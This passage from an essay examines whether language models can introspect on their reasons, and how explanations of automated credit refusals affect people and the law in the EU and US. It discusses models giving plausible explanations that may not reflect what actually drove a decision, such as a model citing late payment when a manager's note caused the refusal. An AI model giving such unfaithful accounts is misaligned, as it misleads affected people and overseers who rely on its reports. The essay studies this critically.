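An accurate report is evidence of introspection only if the model has information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, judges the evidence for it mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that a model's stated judgments about grammar matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models gave. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found privileged access in frontier models, but skill at one self-prediction task didn't carry over easily to others.

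Even Binder's result may have little to do with reasons. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could predict its answer by computing it without outputting it, then reporting some feature of the result. Lucie's model could predict its own refusal in this way without having any information about why it refuses.

Jack Lindsey sets a stricter standard in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A report counts as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

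- **Accuracy.** It describes the internal state correctly.
- **Grounding.** It depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- **Internality.** The influence stays inside the model. Rereading its own refusal and inferring that it must have disliked something doesn't count.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words. A model with an impulse to write "love" doesn't report the impulse by writing "love".

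Lindsey tested whether models' self-reports are grounded in their internal states by using concept injection, adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asking the model whether it notices anything. The models could report accurately but did so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise altered hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that this changed the models' reports.

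In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that experiments have established introspection in language models. They re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. The models might therefore have worked out the labels from the input alone. They also found that models asked to detect tampering with their internal states couldn't reliably tell it from an odd change to the input, so the models may only have noticed that something was unusual.

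That second finding matters less if one only wants reports that depend on internal states, because a report that something seems odd is one. But such a report is too vague for Lucie, who needs the model to identify late payment as what counted against her. Naming a concept that happens to be active isn't enough either. As with the vector for "mouse" in the rhyme experiment, strengthening a "late payment" state might only make the model more likely to write those words, whatever had produced the decision.

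Researchers could separate these possibilities by altering the state only while the model decides, not while it explains its decision. They would also have to compare decisions with the same outcome but different causes, such as one refusal due to a late payment and another due to a low income. Otherwise the model could infer a plausible reason from the outcome. If the model still named the right cause, its explanations would be much better evidence about its decisions than any report of an injected concept. Even then, the cause would be a motivating reason only if the model treated it as counting against the loan.

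### Shoppers and stockings

People make similar mistakes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. The experiment is essentially a hint test with people instead of models. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, so an outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description closely.

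Later research has found people's reports of their own reasons to be more accurate than earlier studies suggested. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the ones they use is about 0.80. GPT-4o mini reached 0.75 on this narrow task, but only after training on correct reports.

It would be unfair to reject a model's explanations for an error rate that the bank accepts from its loan officers. But that doesn't make any particular explanation true. If the officer and the model both tell Lucie that she was refused for paying late, when both were really following the manager's note, both explanations are false. As Peters argued, people also tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give, whereas a model that starts afresh with each customer has no memory of what it told Lucie. Within a single conversation, a model does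 read its earlier words, so a reason it writes before deciding can constrain the decision, unlike one written afterwards.

The comparison also leaves out the bank's ability to check. The bank can rerun the model on Lucie's file without the manager's note as often as it likes, in a separate conversation each time, whereas an officer who has read the note can't judge the file again as if they hadn't. The bank therefore has much less excuse for accepting the model's stated reasons without testing them.

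## What people infer from explanations and what the law requires

Lucie can't rerun the bank's model. She has only the explanation the bank sends her, and even a true explanation may give her a false belief about the model. Researchers have rarely checked what people take from explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers that used terms for explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them (0.7%) reported a study with people, which is very few for a field that aims to make models understandable to people. The figure probably overstates the neglect, since many papers found this way merely apply an existing XAI method to a scientific problem and have no users to test.

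Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most of the systems gave shallow explanations. Interactive explanations, which adapt to the user, best helped people make sense of a system, but designers used them least.

### Experts, placebos and wrong advice

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who ought to find XAI displays easy to read. The researchers watched 11 of them use two tools to look for common problems in a model, and surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP and a readable type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

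Explanations can also earn trust without containing any information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason and 94% if they heard a real one. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed. For 20 pages, the empty reason was no more effective than giving none.

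Eiband and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They split 30 users of a prototype nutrition app into three groups, which received recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The groups given real and empty explanations had similar trust in the app. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. If people weigh reasons more carefully when more is at stake, as the 20-page request suggests, an empty reason may not satisfy someone who has been refused a mortgage.

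The largest of these experiments, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), had about 1,600 people judge whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system that was about as accurate as they were gave them advice. The advice improved their results, but explaining it did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which is the kind of over-reliance that Graff warns about.

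In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites four more studies, including one on medical prescriptions, in which feature scores or counterfactuals barely changed how well people used a system's advice.

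In an experiment with 4,250 participants on decisions by public authorities, giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. People tended to see the automated decisions as less fair, but reasons that were specific enough to the individual largely removed this difference. This effect would help an authority that gives false reasons as much as one that gives true reasons, because participants judged how fair the decision seemed, not whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

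### Explanations that people can check

Explanations sometimes do help. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them bare answers and gave the others explanations as well. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, even after it became less accurate. The explanations seem to have kept the others more alert. Buijsman also cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and by de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which explanations designed to make the AI system's work easier to check reduced over-reliance and improved people's results.

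These successes have little to do with the model's reasons. Someone who reads a good argument for the answer to a puzzle can see whether the answer is right, even if the chatbot reached it in a different way, as Claude did with its sum. The experiments therefore support giving people normative reasons that they can verify. Lucie can't check a refusal this way, because nothing in her file proves that she will or won't default.

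In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, computer scientist Jessica Hullman offers another reason for the many disappointing results. On some tasks, explanations can barely improve people's decisions. Suppose loan officers predict which customers will default, and 90% of customers repay. An officer who always predicts repayment is right 90% of the time. If the best possible predictions from the customers' full files would be right only 92% of the time, no explanation based on those files can raise that officer's accuracy by more than two percentage points. Hullman wants researchers to work out this upper limit before they run an experiment, and to say what decision the explanation is supposed to improve.

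Hullman also points out that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from a list of feature scores, because the scores come from the file and the prediction, which the reasoner already has. The scores can help only people who would otherwise have missed something in the file. This argument applies to the officer's question of whether a customer will default. Lucie's question is about the model, which she has never seen, so even a perfectly rational Lucie could learn from feature scores.

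None of these experiments measured whether people ended up with true beliefs about a model's reasons, though some research comes closer. Buijsman cites 2021 studies by Chromik and colleagues and by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations didn't improve people's understanding of a system on common measures, such as whether they could predict its output for new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked students what they thought the wolf classifier was using. But these questions test beliefs about what a model's output depends on. As the case of Lucie's missing bonus showed, someone could predict every refusal without knowing whether SmartCredit counts late payment against customers.

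Researchers could test what people infer from explanations by showing them the sentence "Your score is low because you paid late" and asking what follows from it. The options might be that the score would have been higher without the late payment, that the model treats lateness as a bad sign, and that the bank has evidence that late payers default. The sentence could be true even if either of the last two were false, so a reader who drew all three conclusions would be inferring more than the sentence supports.

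### A phone contract for ten euros a month

People like Lucie are the readers who matter most to the law, and the leading European case resembles hers on a smaller scale. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK turned to the data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

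Dun & Bradstreet answered that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019. The company then gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, although it was responsible for doing so.

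CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the other information.

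The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because they are not concise and intelligible. When SmartCredit's bank showed Lucie all the weights, its explanation failed for the same reason. The court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

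The judges derived this right from the GDPR's right to express one's view of an automated decision and contest it. They reasoned that people can't do this properly unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision". They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which XAI researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

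"Actually applied" is the most important phrase in the judgment because it requires the explanation to be faithful. A plausible story about how lenders usually think isn't enough. The court held that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference. Even if "equal weighting" had been true, it would have told CK very little about what to change, as the three rules for Lucie's penalty showed.

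The counterfactual the judges suggested doesn't always reveal the procedure either. In the case of the missing bonus, "Without the late payment, you would have passed" is true, but it would lead Lucie to argue that one late payment shouldn't count for so much, instead of complaining about the bonus. A court that accepts a counterfactual as sufficient should therefore also ask whether it would lead the customer to the right complaint.

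The Vienna court had also worried that a company could send false information without anyone finding out. The EU court ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This may work better than giving CK the means to check everything herself. She could have done little with a formula, but an authority with access to the model could change one entry in her file, run the model again and see whether the company's explanation was right.

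### The law in December 2026

The GDPR applies here only to fully automated decisions, though the court has interpreted this broadly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the court's 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which held that a score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lucie's refusal would easily qualify, because no human took part in it.

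Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would also cover decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's credit, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 27 July an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, until 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the regulation also postponed Article 86. The article isn't in the chapter that contains the main obligations for high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that lists eleven changes to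 the Act, mentions none to this article. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the new date as applying to the high-risk systems themselves. A customer who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would probably first have to show that it already applied.

Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. A lender can't avoid this rule by having an employee sign the refusal, because the assessment need only involve automated processing.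 The directive requires member states to apply it from 20 November 2026. It doesn't cover mortgages, so Lucie would have to rely on the GDPR.

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons. Telling the applicant only that they failed to reach the required score does not meet this requirement. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars that barred lenders from using the complexity of their models as an excuse for not giving reasons. The bureau withdrew them on 12 May 2025, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the duty in the statute remains. A Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions will take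 effect on 1 January 2027.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. For scoring systems, it suggests two ways to choose them. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose Lucie gets 40 points for her payment record and 55 for her income:

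| | Lucie | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Income | 55 | 80 | 70 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income if she is compared with people who just passed, and in her payment record if she is compared with all applicants. It is 25 points in both cases. Both methods are lawful. They differ in their choice of baseline, which also affects SHAP and integrated gradients. Listing several reasons makes the choice less important, but a notice usually contains no more than four.

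The notice also needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if she must guess whether she has lived at her address for too short a time. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats such notices and counterfactual explanations together as "feature-highlighting explanations". Both include only a few of many features, so whoever chooses them influences what a refused applicant will try to change.

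### Whose reasons the rules ask for

An explanation of a refusal could describe how the model reached its result, justify the lender's decision, or help the customer contest it. The table matches each purpose with the closest legal wording and the methods most likely to serve it.

| Purpose | Closest legal wording | What could serve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe how the model reached its result | "The procedure and principles actually applied"; factors actually scored | A readable model; repeated runs on altered files; interventions on internal states |
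| Justify the decision | "The main elements of the decision taken" | A statement by the lender of its rules, the facts and its evidence that the score is reliable |
| Help the customer contest it | The GDPR's right to express a view and contest the decision | A copy of the customer's data; counterfactuals checked by running the model again |

None of these rules requires a motivating reason. The court asked for the procedure, its principles and the data used, which are explanatory reasons in the broad sense, although its phrase "the reasons which led to that decision" may sound like a request for a motivating reason. A system can have explanatory reasons without treating anything as counting for or against a loan. Taylor's doubt that automated systems can supply the reasons people want is therefore a weaker objection to the judgment than to what people hope to get from a right to explanation.

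Górski wants the law to put more weight on justification. When people ask a judge to explain a ruling, they expect facts, legal provisions and an argument, not a pattern of firing neurons, but Górski thinks XAI often gives them something like a description of the neurons. In earlier research by Górski and others, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM had marked the passages that most influenced a classifier's output. Tax lawyers also found such explanations quite unlike the arguments they were used to.

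A lender can use a score much as a judge uses an expert witness. Górski notes that Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinion, but they can't justify a ruling just by saying that an expert decided the matter. By the same standard, a bank would have to explain why a score of 550 is good evidence about customers like Lucie and why that evidence is strong enough to refuse her. No attribution method can provide these reasons, because they depend on default rates and lending policy.

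A justification alone could hide the real cause of a refusal, such as a senior manager's note. Górski's proposal would also require a technical explanation, so the bank would have to admit that the note had caused the refusal and say whether it still stood by the decision without the note.

A short list of checked facts may be more useful than either for contesting a decision. Lucie needs to know which data the bank used, whether they are correct, and what would have changed the result. The bank can provide this without a theory of what SmartCredit's internal states represent.

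### For and against a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People who know the rules can plan to meet them, and those who know how a decision was made can challenge its mistakes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that a state must justify its power to its citizens, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They think such a right is either unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies elsewhere.

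They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right. CK's case gives their view some support. The most suspicious thing about it was that she was refused despite her good score, and the EU court noted that the company might have to remedy this mismatch by giving her the profile it had made for the phone operator. Access to her own data might have served her nearly as well as an explanation.

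It is hard to know how rare the other cases are, because a mistake that only an explanation would reveal goes uncounted until someone explains the decision. A low number of known cases could mean that such mistakes are rare or that companies seldom explain their decisions. The effort an explanation takes also matters. One extra run of SmartCredit would show Lucie whether her late payment made a difference, and a right to that information could be worth having even if it rarely exposed an error.

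Another objection to the right is that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. An explanation helps someone defend her interests only if it is true and she can check it. In some decisions, such as hiring for a new kind of job, nobody can fix the criteria in advance. A decision-maker who uses only criteria others can verify may then choose worse candidates. Credit scoring is less open-ended, because a bank eventually finds out who repaid.

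Buijsman argues for explanations by appealing to results, which critics of explanations care about most. London (2019), for example, holds that an accurate medical system can be worth using even if nobody can explain it. Buijsman replies that the accuracy of a system can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because they put in less effort.

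The case of the recruiters is a good reason to doubt that accuracy is enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that there is limited evidence that explanations help, but argues that the disappointing experiments can't show what understanding would do, because current XAI methods fail to give people any real understanding. This reply is fair, since people in some of the experiments couldn't predict the system's outputs any better after seeing explanations. But it also means that those experiments don't support requiring the explanations companies can provide today.

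Buijsman's second argument concerns mistakes discovered later. Lucie may agree with the bank about every fact in her file and still object to what it concluded from them. To argue against the bank's reasoning, she has to know what it was, and she can't learn that from a copy of her data or from figures on the system's overall accuracy.

Buijsman argues that organisations can still use opaque systems in important decisions, but should avoid using them where the system's output is nearly the same as the final decision. For example, one medical system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors then diagnose from the test results, and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system. At a health insurer, an AI system scores claims and the company automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without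 AI assistance, so a person can give reasons for every rejection.

A bank could treat mortgages the same way, automatically approving customers with high scores and sending everyone else to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. If the officer refused Lucie, she would get a human's reasons, with their strengths and weaknesses. The officer still wouldn't be fully independent of SmartCredit. Officers would soon work out that the files they received had scored too low for automatic approval, unless the bank mixed in some that had passed.
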